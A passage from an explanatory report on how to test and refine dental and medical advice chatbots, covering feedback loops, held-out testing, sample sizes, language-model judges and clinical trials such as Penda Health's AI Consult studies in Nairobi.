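The most direct safeguard is to record the clinician's view before showing them the chatbot's advice. Adam and colleagues (2022) recommend recording it again immediately afterwards to measure how far the chatbot changed it. Because this takes time, they propose doing it for a random fraction of patients. In the simple model, the chatbot would agree with these independent views only 74% of the time, which would show that the 97% figure is misleading. A new version trained only on the independent views could reach an error rate of 10% in one cycle.

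This seems to conflict with Lopez and colleagues' advice to prevent content steering by getting the chatbot's view before giving one's own. A clinic can do both if the dentist writes the first opinion in a field that the chatbot cannot read. Independent opinions still contain noise and shared bias, so a panel of dentists who habitually prescribe amoxicillin will continue to teach the chatbot to recommend it.

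Keeping some cases free of AI gives the developer a continuing supply of decisions that the chatbot hasn't influenced, and might also help clinicians stay in practice. These cases need to be chosen at random. If dentists choose when to switch the chatbot off, they may do so for easy patients, and the results will not apply to difficult ones. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a related shortcut, monitoring only patients who received no preventive treatment. Treatment hasn't altered their outcomes, but clinicians had reasons for not treating them. Random selection also withholds the chatbot from patients it might have helped. Using records from before the chatbot arrived avoids that problem, but those records go out of date.

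Labeling AI-influenced records lets a developer find and exclude them later. He and colleagues want permanent tags on machine-written text, and the researchers who simulated 130,000 admissions concluded that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model. A useful label for a treatment chatbot would include its version, what it recommended and whether the clinician had seen the recommendation before deciding. A tag reading only "AI used" wouldn't show whether a dentist copied the plan or rejected it.

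Excluding every case in which the clinician followed the chatbot also distorts the feedback. In the example where clinicians adopt 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, the chatbot was wrong in 60% of the remaining cases, compared with 20% overall. Those cases are useful for finding mistakes, but they give a poor estimate of how common mistakes are.

Later patient outcomes, such as whether a tooth was still working after two years or whether an infection spread, offer a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But the advice can affect those outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can remain accurate after it enters use and still harm patients. A model can also appear less accurate because it helped patients. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated clinicians who acted on a model's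 warnings and prevented the harm it predicted. The model's measured accuracy fell substantially although the model had not changed, and a developer who didn't account for the clinicians' actions might have withdrawn it.

If the cracked molar is extracted, the developer cannot learn from the outcome whether the tooth would have survived. The developer would have to compare similar molars whose dentists decided without the chatbot, which is another reason to keep the chatbot out of some cases.

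## Testing a refined chatbot before anyone uses it

Before any patient depends on a refined chatbot, its developer needs to test whether its advice on new cases is better than the old version's and at least as safe. "Validation" can mean much less than this. Santonocito and colleagues use the word for cross-checking their orthodontic chatbot's answers against trusted sources, which can catch wrong answers but can't show whether the experts' corrections helped.

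Quality and safety need separate tests because a refinement can improve one and damage the other. Corrections that make a chatbot more likely to recommend root canal treatment might raise its average score but make it slower to send someone with a swollen neck to hospital. The developer has to show that quality has improved, but only that any loss of safety is smaller than a limit chosen beforehand.

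### Building the test

The developer first freezes the old and refined versions of the chatbot, including the model, instructions, documents, stored examples and randomness settings. Recording the product's name is not enough because, as *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* (2026) points out, the same name can refer to different underlying models over time. The old version also has to answer the test cases again, because a developer who reuses its old score could mistake a change in the questions or graders for a change in the chatbot.

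Testers also need to check the inputs they give a chatbot. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on patient records from a South African hospital, then discovered that they had supplied the radiology reports as images too small to read. Legible images raised one model's average score by 0.37 on a five-point scale, about twice the gap between the best model and the sixth best.

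Next, the developer sets aside held-out cases, keeping them away from everyone and everything involved in the refinement. All questions about one patient should go on the same side of the split, which splitting the questions at random doesn't ensure. If a dentist corrected an answer about a patient's abscess, a second question about the same patient would partly test the chatbot's memory. Holding out whole topics shows whether corrections about toothache have changed the advice on subjects that nobody corrected, such as knocked-out teeth. The largest share of cases should cover topics close to the corrections, since Roy Choudhury and colleagues' system failed almost completely on questions that resembled the ones it had learned from.

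The reviewers should not have given feedback during the refinement, because if they taught the chatbot a bad habit, they will mark it as correct. They also shouldn't know which version wrote each answer. ADA News' *Dentist vs. chatbot answers to patient questions* describes a study in which nine dentists rated answers to 20 questions from Reddit without knowing which came from ChatGPT and which from other dentists. They generally preferred ChatGPT's. Two versions of one chatbot are harder to tell apart because they write alike, although a refinement that makes answers longer may reveal which version is new.

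Even blinded reviewers can be careless. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), one of three physicians called 87.8% of the answers in one set unsafe, after calling 5.8% unsafe in another. That physician gave nearly identical reasons for 79 of 90 answers and flagged none as cut off, while the other two flagged 17 and 19. The researchers excluded those ratings, which seems right. But a developer should write the rule for excluding reviewers before the test, to avoid being tempted to drop those who dislike the new version.

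The developer also has to set the safety limit before the test. A non-inferiority test checks whether the new version could plausibly be worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Suppose the old version makes severe errors in 3% of cases, and the developer will tolerate a rise of up to 1 percentage point. If the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.5 points to a rise of 0.8, the new version passes. If it runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 3, the new version fails, because the test was too small to rule out a rise of more than 1 point.

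*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) used this kind of test to compare graders. A jury of ten language models checked whether clinical summaries contained particular facts, and the paper compared the jury's verdicts with the majority view of seven physicians. The jury's agreement with that majority, measured by kappa, was about 15 points higher than a single physician's, with an interval from 1 point lower to 29 points higher. The jury was therefore unlikely to be more than slightly worse than a single physician, though this doesn't prove that it was better.

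Small losses within the allowed margin can add up over several releases. If five releases in a row each raise the severe error rate by almost 1 percentage point, the rate goes from 3% to almost 8% without any release failing its test. Comparing each release with the safest earlier version prevents this.

The plan must also say how to count refusals and crashes. In Bassett and colleagues' study, two Claude models returned diagnoses for only about 65% of cases, mainly because they accepted no more than 100 images at a time, and the researchers left the missing cases out of the scores. This exclusion is reasonable for comparing the quality of diagnoses, but a clinic would also need to know that the models gave no answer for about a third of cases.

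Finally, the developer rechecks what used to be right. In this invented example, both versions answer the same 200 cases.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 128 | 12 |
| Old version wrong | 22 | 38 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, but 12 patients who would have received correct advice now would not. Someone should read all 12 answers, because one that fails to tell a patient to call an ambulance could matter more than the 22 improvements. Some of the 12 errors may be due to chance, since most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so it helps to run each case several times. The gain is also uncertain, because only the 34 cases where the versions differ help show which is better. Two equally good versions would split those cases at least as unevenly as 22 to 12 about 12% of the time.

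### A pilot that re-asked only the failures

An early dental study shows how easily a test can make a chatbot appear to have improved when it hasn't. In *Assessing the Accuracy, Completeness, and Reliability of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Responses in Dentistry*, Molena, Macedo and colleagues (2024) collected 30 questions from ten experts and asked ChatGPT 3.5 to answer them. One researcher scored the answers for accuracy from 1 to 6. Nine answers scored 1 or 2, and the team asked those nine questions again three days later. The average score for the nine rose from 1.22 to 3.22, which raised the average for all 30 from 4.17 to 4.80. The team attributed the gain to machine learning and concluded that the chatbot had refined its answers over time.

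Regression to the mean could produce the same result. When scores depend partly on luck, the worst ones usually reflect some bad luck, so they tend to improve on a second try. Suppose a chatbot has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, and it gets 21 of 30 right. If a researcher asks the nine failed questions again, about six of the new answers will be right. That raises the total to 27 out of 30, or 90%, although the chatbot has not improved. If the researcher asked all 30 questions again, about 21 answers would be right.

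In the pilot, the 21 questions the team didn't repeat averaged about 5.4 out of 6, so repeating them could hardly have raised their scores and might well have lowered them. At least five of the nine repeated answers still scored 2 or less. The average rose because a few answers scored much higher, as one would expect from sampling new answers at random. The paper doesn't describe giving the chatbot any corrections, and asking a model a question does not change its parameters. OpenAI might have updated ChatGPT during those three days, but the effect of an update can't be distinguished from luck in this study.

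In a later study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Oral Health Consultations*, Shen, Zhang and Liu (2026) put nine questions to six chatbots and repeated them all after two weeks. Overall, the scores did not change significantly. Kimi-K2, which had the lowest average in the first round, improved the most, from 3.76 to 4.12 out of 5, while the two chatbots with the highest averages fell slightly. If the researchers had retested only Kimi-K2, they might have mistaken its higher score for learning.

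A developer who collects a chatbot's worst answers, refines the chatbot and then tests it on the same questions can overestimate the improvement, because some of those answers would have improved on a second run without the refinement. Running the old version on the questions again shows how many, and testing on held-out cases avoids the problem.

### How many cases are enough

Small tests leave a wide range of possibilities open. For an observed share p of right answers among n cases, Wilson's formula gives the 95% confidence interval, with z set to 1.96:

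(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The best version of *Dental Loop Chatbot* answered 10 of 15 questions correctly. The formula gives a range from about 42% to 85%, so the chatbot could be wrong more often than right or could be quite good. (The more cautious exact method gives the slightly wider range of 38% to 88% quoted earlier.)

Newer dental tests have the same weakness. A benchmark by Brizuela Velasco (2026) tested eight models on 30 questions, asking each question once. GPT-5.2 scored 96.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.0%, a difference of two questions. Their Wilson confidence intervals, 83% to 99% and 74% to 97%, overlap heavily. The benchmark shows that current models answer such questions well, but it is too small to rank the top models.

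To compare two versions on the same cases, a developer needs about 7.85 × d ÷ g² cases, where d is the share of cases on which exactly one version is right and g is the difference the developer wants to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. In the 200-case example, the versions differed on 17% of cases and the gain was 5 points, so the developer would need about 530 cases.

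Testing safety takes more cases, because severe errors are rare and the tolerable margin is small. Suppose the two versions make severe errors equally often, but on 2% of cases only one of them does. By the same formula, ruling out a rise of 1 percentage point in the severe error rate takes about 1,570 cases, and ruling out a rise of 2 points takes about 390.

A chatbot that makes no severe errors in testing may still make them in use. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean result in 300 cases still allows a rate of about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate is 3 divided by the number of cases, so ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 cases without a severe error.

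These figures assume that the cases are independent, which variants of the same case are not. Wu and colleagues made ten variants of each of their 100 cases by changing details that should not affect the advice, which made 1,100 tasks with the originals. The intraclass correlation, which is 0 when results from the same case are unrelated and 1 when they are identical, was between 0.5 and 0.85. The effective number of cases is the total number of tasks divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each case and ρ is the correlation. Here m is 11, so the 1,100 tasks carry about as much information as 116 to 183 unrelated ones. Wu and colleagues allowed for this by calculating their intervals from whole cases. A dental developer who rewords 30 toothache cases ten times each learns something about the chatbot's sensitivity to wording, but can't claim to have tested it on 300 independent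 cases.

### Guidelines, experts and outcomes

A test also needs a reference standard, a judgement or outcome to score the advice against. Guidelines are the easiest to defend, because anyone can look up the answer and it doesn't depend on the reviewer's habits. *Accuracy and Short-Term Consistency of Generative AI Chatbots* scored five chatbots on root canal questions against American and European guidelines. In *SOS Dental Trauma*, the developers compared their WhatsApp chatbot's answers with the international guidelines on dental injuries. But guidelines contain little about patients with unusual combinations of problems, and a chatbot may score well just by repeating them, as in the Dental Loop test.

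Expert panels can assess individual patients' cases, as the three orthodontists did in Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan's study of braces and aligners. But experts disagree and can all be wrong. Even a specialist's actual advice to a colleague may need revision before it can serve as a standard. Other specialists who reviewed the consultations for Wu and colleagues' benchmark made minor changes to the recommendations or added missing details in 61% of cases.

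Bassett and colleagues checked the diagnoses they had used to score ten models. Pairs of specialists had agreed on these diagnoses for 300 patients. The researchers gave their most senior specialists the 20 cases in which the models and the pairs disagreed most. When scored against the senior specialists' diagnoses, nine of the ten models did better than the original pairs. The models averaged 2.93 out of 5 and the pairs 2.57.

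That is good evidence that some of the models' apparent mistakes were the panels' mistakes, but weaker evidence that the models were better in general. The cases were chosen for extreme disagreement, so they were the ones in which a panel was most likely to have made a mistake, which is another example of regression to the mean. The senior specialists also saw both sets of diagnoses, and a well-written explanation from a model could have swayed them.

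Patient outcomes are the measure closest to what matters, but the new version has none because nobody has followed its advice yet. The developer can still answer some questions from old records. For example, if a dentist opened a tooth and found a crack, the developer can give the chatbot the notes made beforehand and check whether it suspects one. Records are much less useful for choosing between treatments, for the same reason as with the extracted molar.

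A sensible test would check the chatbot's answers against guidelines where these are clear, its diagnoses against later findings, and the rest against the judgement of an independent panel. Reporting the three sets of results separately would keep good scores on guideline questions from hiding poor judgement about individual patients.

### Language models as judges

Testing two versions of a chatbot on 1,570 cases produces 3,140 answers, more than most dentists would agree to read. Developers therefore often have a language model, called a model judge, grade them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that model judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. The agreement rate depends on what counts as agreement. In one study, a judge matched at least one expert on 83% of answers but the majority of experts on only 51%.

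The dental evidence on using language models to score chatbots is discouraging. Shen and colleagues had two dentists and three language models score chatbots' answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, logic, practicality, terminology and completeness. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.86 for the dentists, 0.54 for the models and only 0.22 between the two groups. Although the models' scores were on average 0.39 points lower than the dentists', the models seemed to miss important omissions. The largest disagreements concerned prevention and safety for patients with special needs. Most answers were good, and a narrow range of scores lowers this kind of correlation, but this can't fully explain the low agreement between the groups, because the dentists agreed well with each other over the same range.

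Bassett and colleagues had better results with a jury of three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compared the jury's scores with the expert panels' scores for 300 diagnoses, and had a second human panel rescore 30 of them. On diagnosis, the rank correlation with the original panels (1 is a perfect match) was 0.68 for the jury and 0.40 for the second panel. On safety, it was 0.52 for the jury and 0.29 for the second panel, but the jury's advantage almost disappeared under weighted kappa, which accounts for the size of each disagreement (0.33 against 0.32). The jury therefore matched the original panels about as well as other specialists did, or better, but the specialists themselves did not agree closely about safety.

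The judges' different tasks probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Bassett and colleagues gave the jury the experts' diagnosis and asked how well each answer matched it, while Shen and colleagues asked for general ratings of quality. Wu and colleagues' grader also had a narrow task, matching recommendations to a list that physicians had already rated. Its kappa with physicians was 0.804, compared with 0.784 between physicians. A developer using a model judge should therefore have experts write the standard and have the judge match answers to it.

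Judges also tend to be strict about safety. Bassett and colleagues' jury scored about 1 point lower than the panels, so the researchers adjusted its scores to fit the panels' scale. The adjustment cut the share of each model's cases that counted as severe risks from 10% to 18% down to 2% or less, even with a higher cut-off. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found that its model jury scored safety 0.95 points lower than clinicians did. A constant difference matters little when the same judge grades both versions, but it means the judge's error rate can't be used to estimate the real one.

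Strict judges can still save work by screening answers. The safety judge in *Judge-dependent safety gains* flagged 53 of 120 answers (44%) as unsafe. These included all of the roughly eight answers that physicians considered unsafe, although only 15% of the judge's flags were right. Physicians who checked only the flagged answers would have had less than half as many to read. However, eight unsafe answers are too few to rule out that the judge would miss almost a third of them in the long run.

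Philipp and colleagues found that four of five models rated their own answers more favourably than models from other families did, so the judge should come from a different developer than the model behind either version of the chatbot. Seven of the nine judge models almost never abstained from judging an answer, whereas physicians abstained more often as questions became harder.

Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges. With that figure, the formula for case variants gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Afrasyab notes that agreement within a panel of models shows that its verdicts are reliable, but not that they are valid.

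Jurors can also differ greatly in how they score each kind of harm. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five models score medical answers for seven kinds of harm and took the median. One juror's scores for social harm were twice the jury's average, while another's scores for false or incomplete information were 0.4 times the average. The median limits any one juror's influence, but it would also discard a correct warning from a lone juror. One of the five models had also written the answers, and Philipp and colleagues' results suggest it is best not to have a model score its own answers.

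A direct way to test an LLM judge is to plant errors and see whether it finds them. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) inserted errors into 416 records of AI systems carrying out tasks in patients' charts. Six judges did better when they could see the clinical evidence. A medical model did worse than a general one and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. The benchmark's original grader accepted all 38 records in which the system had skipped a laboratory check. Together, the judges and a rule-based checker with access to the full chart found 97% of the planted errors. The developer of a dental chatbot could delete the advice to go to hospital from some correct answers about swelling and count how often the judge flagged the omission.

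Few studies check their judges this carefully. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) examined 49 studies and found that 36 reported no test for bias. None tested whether the judge graded the severity of errors correctly, which matters most when comparing safety. A judge can also be good at one criterion and poor at another. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) therefore calibrated its judge separately on each criterion, using physicians' ratings of 110 cases, and kept another 190 for the test.

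### Checking for memorised cases

A model may already have been trained on cases that were held out of the refinement. Bokov and colleagues' 190 cases were new to the judge, but all came from published reports that may have been in the models' training data. Once a benchmark is public, developers can also train on it, deliberately or by accident.

Wu and colleagues released 30% of the NOHARM cases and kept 70% private. To see how cheating by memorising the public cases would affect scores, they gave Gemini 3.5 Flash those cases and the expert recommendations along with each question, and fine-tuned a small medical model, MedGemma 1.5 4B, on the public cases and their variants. Both systems scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the models in the main study showed such a gap, and models that did well on one part generally did well on the other (correlation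 0.95).

The test is good at catching wholesale memorisation, but is less likely to catch a developer who trained on a few of the cases, or who tried many versions and kept the one with the best public score. The correlation is weaker evidence than the absence of a gap, because it would stay high even if every model's public score were inflated by the same amount. Some of the models answered the questions before the public release in June 2026, so they could not have learned from it.

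A developer can test a refined chatbot by comparing its accuracy on the corrected cases with its accuracy on similar cases held out of the refinement. If it answers 95% of the corrected cases properly but only 75% of the held-out ones, it has probably memorised corrections without learning the rule behind them. The held-out cases become a less reliable test each time the developer looks at the results and adjusts the chatbot, because the next version fits those cases a little better. A final test therefore needs some cases that nobody has used before.

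### Reporting the test

Readers can judge a test only if they know how the researchers ran it. The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART) is a reporting standard for studies of chatbots that give health advice. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study of advice about vegetarian and vegan diets, followed CHART by reporting the exact models, how and when the researchers accessed them, where the questions came from, how the researchers collected and scored the answers, and how they chose the sample size. CHART also emphasises keeping the original answers and reporting potentially harmful ones.

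The standard addresses a problem described in *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, which cites an earlier review that found chatbot studies were inconsistent in how they reported model versions, dates and prompts. Without those details, nobody can repeat a test or tell whether its results still apply. *Accuracy and Short-Term Consistency of Generative AI Chatbots*, which followed CHART, gives the three days in July 2025 on which its researchers questioned the chatbots, so a reader in late 2026 can see that the results describe older models.

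Readers also need to know how many corrections the developer used to refine the chatbot, who supplied them, which cases the developer held out for testing, and how many earlier versions it tested on those cases. Full reporting lets others find weaknesses in a study's design, though it doesn't fix them. Molena and colleagues stated that they had repeated only the nine lowest-scoring questions, so readers can see that the improvement may have been luck.

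## Testing the chatbot with clinicians and patients

A refined chatbot can do well on held-out cases without helping anyone, because the score measures only its answers. To benefit, patients also have to describe the problem, recognise good advice and act on it.

Suppose a chatbot tells 95% of people who report a swollen face and difficulty swallowing to go to hospital. If only 70% of people with both symptoms mention the difficulty swallowing, and 80% of those who get the right advice follow it, then 53% will go to hospital (0.70 × 0.95 × 0.80). Raising the chatbot's accuracy to 99% would increase this to 55%, while getting 90% of people to mention the symptom would increase it to 68%. If 55% would have gone to hospital without a chatbot, slightly fewer people go when they use the one with 95% accuracy.

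Much of the dental research evaluates only the chatbots' answers. In *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions*, Mysior, Mysior and colleagues (2026) had two dentists rate each of 2,700 chatbot answers in Polish and English. Work on this scale can find dangerous answers, but it can't show what patients would do with them.

### What each kind of test can show

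| Test | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The chatbot runs on real cases, but the clinicians don't see its output | Whether it copes with real, untidy records | How clinicians would respond |
| Simulated cases | People decide what to do in written cases, with or without the chatbot | Whether it changes their decisions | Whether they would act the same way in real life |
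| Randomised trial in care | Chance determines which clinicians or patients use it | Whether it changes treatment and health | Rare harms, other settings, later versions |
| Monitoring after release | The developer tracks use, complaints and injuries | Technical faults, some rare harms, changes over time | What would have happened without it |

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, used most of these on AI Consult, its tool for checking clinicians' work. AI Consult sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red marks a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge but can then ignore. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who see patients on their own after three years of study and a supervised year of practice.

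*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda first audited 100 cases handled with an earlier version of the tool. One had too little documentation to judge, and the reviewers found no unsafe advice in the other 99. By the rule of three, that result is still consistent with an unsafe rate of up to about 3%.

Penda then gave the new version to half of its clinicians and ran it silently for the rest. In the first weeks, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound. A silent trial alone would therefore have made the tool look useful without showing that clinicians weren't acting on its alerts. One cause was that the system had slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and its feedback often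 came late.

Asking users whether they like a tool is easier than any of these tests but provides much less evidence. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues, 2026), 29 doctors and medical students in Portugal tried a clinical chatbot for five working days and rated its help with decisions at 4.16 out of 5 on average. The company that makes the chatbot ran the study without a comparison group and did not check whether the answers were right.

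### Physicians and written cases

Wu and colleagues tested 101 American generalist physicians on the cases from their NOHARM benchmark. They used a crossover design, so each physician worked under every condition and served as their own comparison. Each wrote management plans for six cases: two using internet search and standard references without AI, two using GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two using any resource they liked. The researchers balanced the order of the conditions and scored the 606 plans with the rubrics and automated grader they had used for the chatbots.

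Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, though Wu and colleagues call the gains modest. Physicians with AI still scored below many AI systems alone.

Judging from the chat logs, this may be because the physicians often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. They consulted it in 222 cases, with an average of only 1.8 exchanges per case, and those who sent more messages did not write better plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4, because each had included something that the other missed.

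No physician produced those combined plans, and doctors lose rubric points for leaving out routine counselling that a real patient might get anyway. The physicians who chose to use AI also scored much higher than those who did not, but this comparison was not randomised, and differences in skill or case difficulty could explain some of the gap. The randomised result is sounder. It shows that access to AI improves written plans for puzzling outpatient cases, but it does not show that patients recover better.

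Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and other institutions ran the study, with support from Stanford, US government research agencies and charitable foundations. Three of the researchers report consulting for Google or Google DeepMind.

### Members of the public

Patients have less knowledge than physicians to guide what they tell a chatbot. The largest test of how they manage came from the University of Oxford, working with MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, and other institutions. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, reports that it involved 1,298 British adults and ten medical scenarios written by doctors, ranging from a common cold to gallstones. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use a chatbot or rely on other methods, such as online searches and their own judgement, and scored whether they identified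 the likely condition and chose the right next step, such as seeing a GP or going to A&E.

Chatbot users made no better decisions than the control group, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, although the same models did well on standard tests without human users. Participants often didn't know what information to provide, and small changes in wording led to very different answers. They also struggled to tell the good advice from the bad when an answer contained both. In 30 conversations that the researchers read, people often left out facts or got them wrong, and the chatbots sometimes misled them (Nature Asia, 2026).

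Participants acted out a written scenario. Someone with a real headache can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, but may also be too frightened or ill to explain things clearly. The study couldn't measure injuries because nobody needed treatment.

The Oxford study appeared in February 2026, so the chatbots it tested are older than those patients now use. Newer ones may do better if they ask for missing facts, although the models in Afrasyab's experiment often answered confidently when half of the user's message was missing. In the Oxford study, tests with simulated users also did not predict the problems real people had, so a developer can't replace this kind of study by having one language model play the patient for another.

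### Fewer errors in Nairobi

The Penda study by Korom and colleagues ran in 15 real clinics from January to April 2025. Clinicians at each clinic were randomly assigned to work with or without AI Consult's alerts. The final comparison covered 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. The study excluded dental visits.

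A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. These figures imply that the panel found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

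The reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two of them judged the same treatment, their agreement was low (kappa 0.22). They also saw only the notes, not the patients. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more, and their notes were longer by the end of the study, so some of the improvement may reflect better documentation rather than better care.

These results also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by 4.3%, which could easily be chance. Penda then made the system faster, coached clinicians and told them how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it. A clinic that installed the same software without the coaching might see much less benefit.

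All 36 clinicians who had the tool and answered a survey said it improved the care they gave. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not answer. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physician reviewers and took part in the analysis, which makes the later independent trial more valuable.

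### No clear change in patients' health

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report the later randomised trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. It again randomly assigned clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, a missed diagnosis and death. Independent Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

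Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The difference probably reversed because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the other group, so if its patients tended to do badly, the raw figures would make AI Consult look worse than it was.

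The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Their estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible.

In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the clinician's recorded treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool. Better plans didn't measurably improve patients' health, perhaps because about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure anyway and outcomes were measured over only 14 days. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her find signs of a heart defect in a baby. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. One case can't show that the tool works, but benefits like this could be real and still be too rare or too slow to show up in a two-week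 average.

The tool did not change how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics to patients with fever. Agweyu and colleagues attribute this partly to habit. Dentists might likewise keep prescribing antibiotics for toothache even when a chatbot advises against them.

Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to AI Consult, and the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the trial, says the tool was safe. But in the paper's discussion, Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms, and that finding no difference does not prove equal safety. Even with no attributed injuries among 4,693 patients, the true rate could be as high as about one in 1,600. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts judged 4.2% of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

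The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and PATH, a global health organisation, sponsored it. The research team included the KEMRI–Wellcome Trust programme in Kenya, the University of Birmingham and Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

### What monitoring picks up

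Penda's staff also filed 12 safety reports during the earlier study, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had AI Consult. Reviewers found no case in which its advice had created a new risk. In three cases it had failed to suggest a safer course, including one in which a woman in early pregnancy received an unsuitable drug.

There were only twelve safety reports, but the physician panel's findings imply treatment errors in about half of nearly 40,000 visits. Most of those errors probably caused no injury that anyone noticed. Safety reports can therefore alert a developer to serious events, but they are almost useless for counting bad advice.

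Monitoring is better at finding faults in the system itself. During the later trial, the team found and corrected a configuration error that had briefly given some clinicians in the control group access to AI Consult.

### Trials in dentistry

Santonocito and colleagues, at the universities of Messina and Catania, tested their orthodontic chatbot on 100 adults starting treatment with braces or aligners at private practices in Sicily. Half received the chatbot and half received leaflets. Five weeks later, examiners measured gum inflammation on a scale from 0 to 4 and plaque on a scale from 0 to 3.

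Gum health usually worsens when orthodontic treatment begins, and it did in both groups. The average inflammation score rose from 0.93 to 1.27 with leaflets and from 0.90 to 1.03 with the chatbot, a statistically significant difference. Plaque also increased less with the chatbot, but that difference could be due to chance, as could the chatbot group's higher scores on a questionnaire about knowledge, cooperation and satisfaction.

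The result is encouraging but uncertain. The questionnaire tables list 20 people in each group, although the trial randomised 50 to each. The researchers had expected inflammation scores to have a standard deviation of 0.88, but the published standard deviations are between 0.01 and 0.12. Such a small spread makes a modest difference look very certain, so an error in those figures could change the conclusion. Five weeks is also too short to show whether patients keep brushing better.

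This chatbot's fixed answers did not include treatment choices for individual patients. A search of studies published since 2025 found no randomised trial of a chatbot giving dental treatment advice to dentists or patients. The closest studies, such as Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan's comparison of advice on braces and aligners, used fictional patients and graded only the answers.

A dental trial can be useful with a few hundred patients in each group. Suppose 20% of patients with an inflamed pulp receive unnecessary antibiotics, and a chatbot for dentists might halve that. By the usual formula, the trial would need about 200 patients in each group. It should randomize dentists rather than patients, because a dentist can't forget the chatbot's advice when treating the next patient. Patients of the same dentist tend to get similar treatment, so this design requires more patients. With 20 patients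 per dentist and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, it would take about 20 dentists and 400 patients in each group.

Rare injuries are much harder to study. Detecting a fall in hospital admissions from two to one per 1,000 patients would take about 23,500 patients in each group, and more if patients of the same dentist receive similar treatment.

A dental trial that counted every return visit as a failure could favour a chatbot that recommends unnecessary amoxicillin. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. They suggest that patients judged their care partly by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed.

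### The cost of waiting

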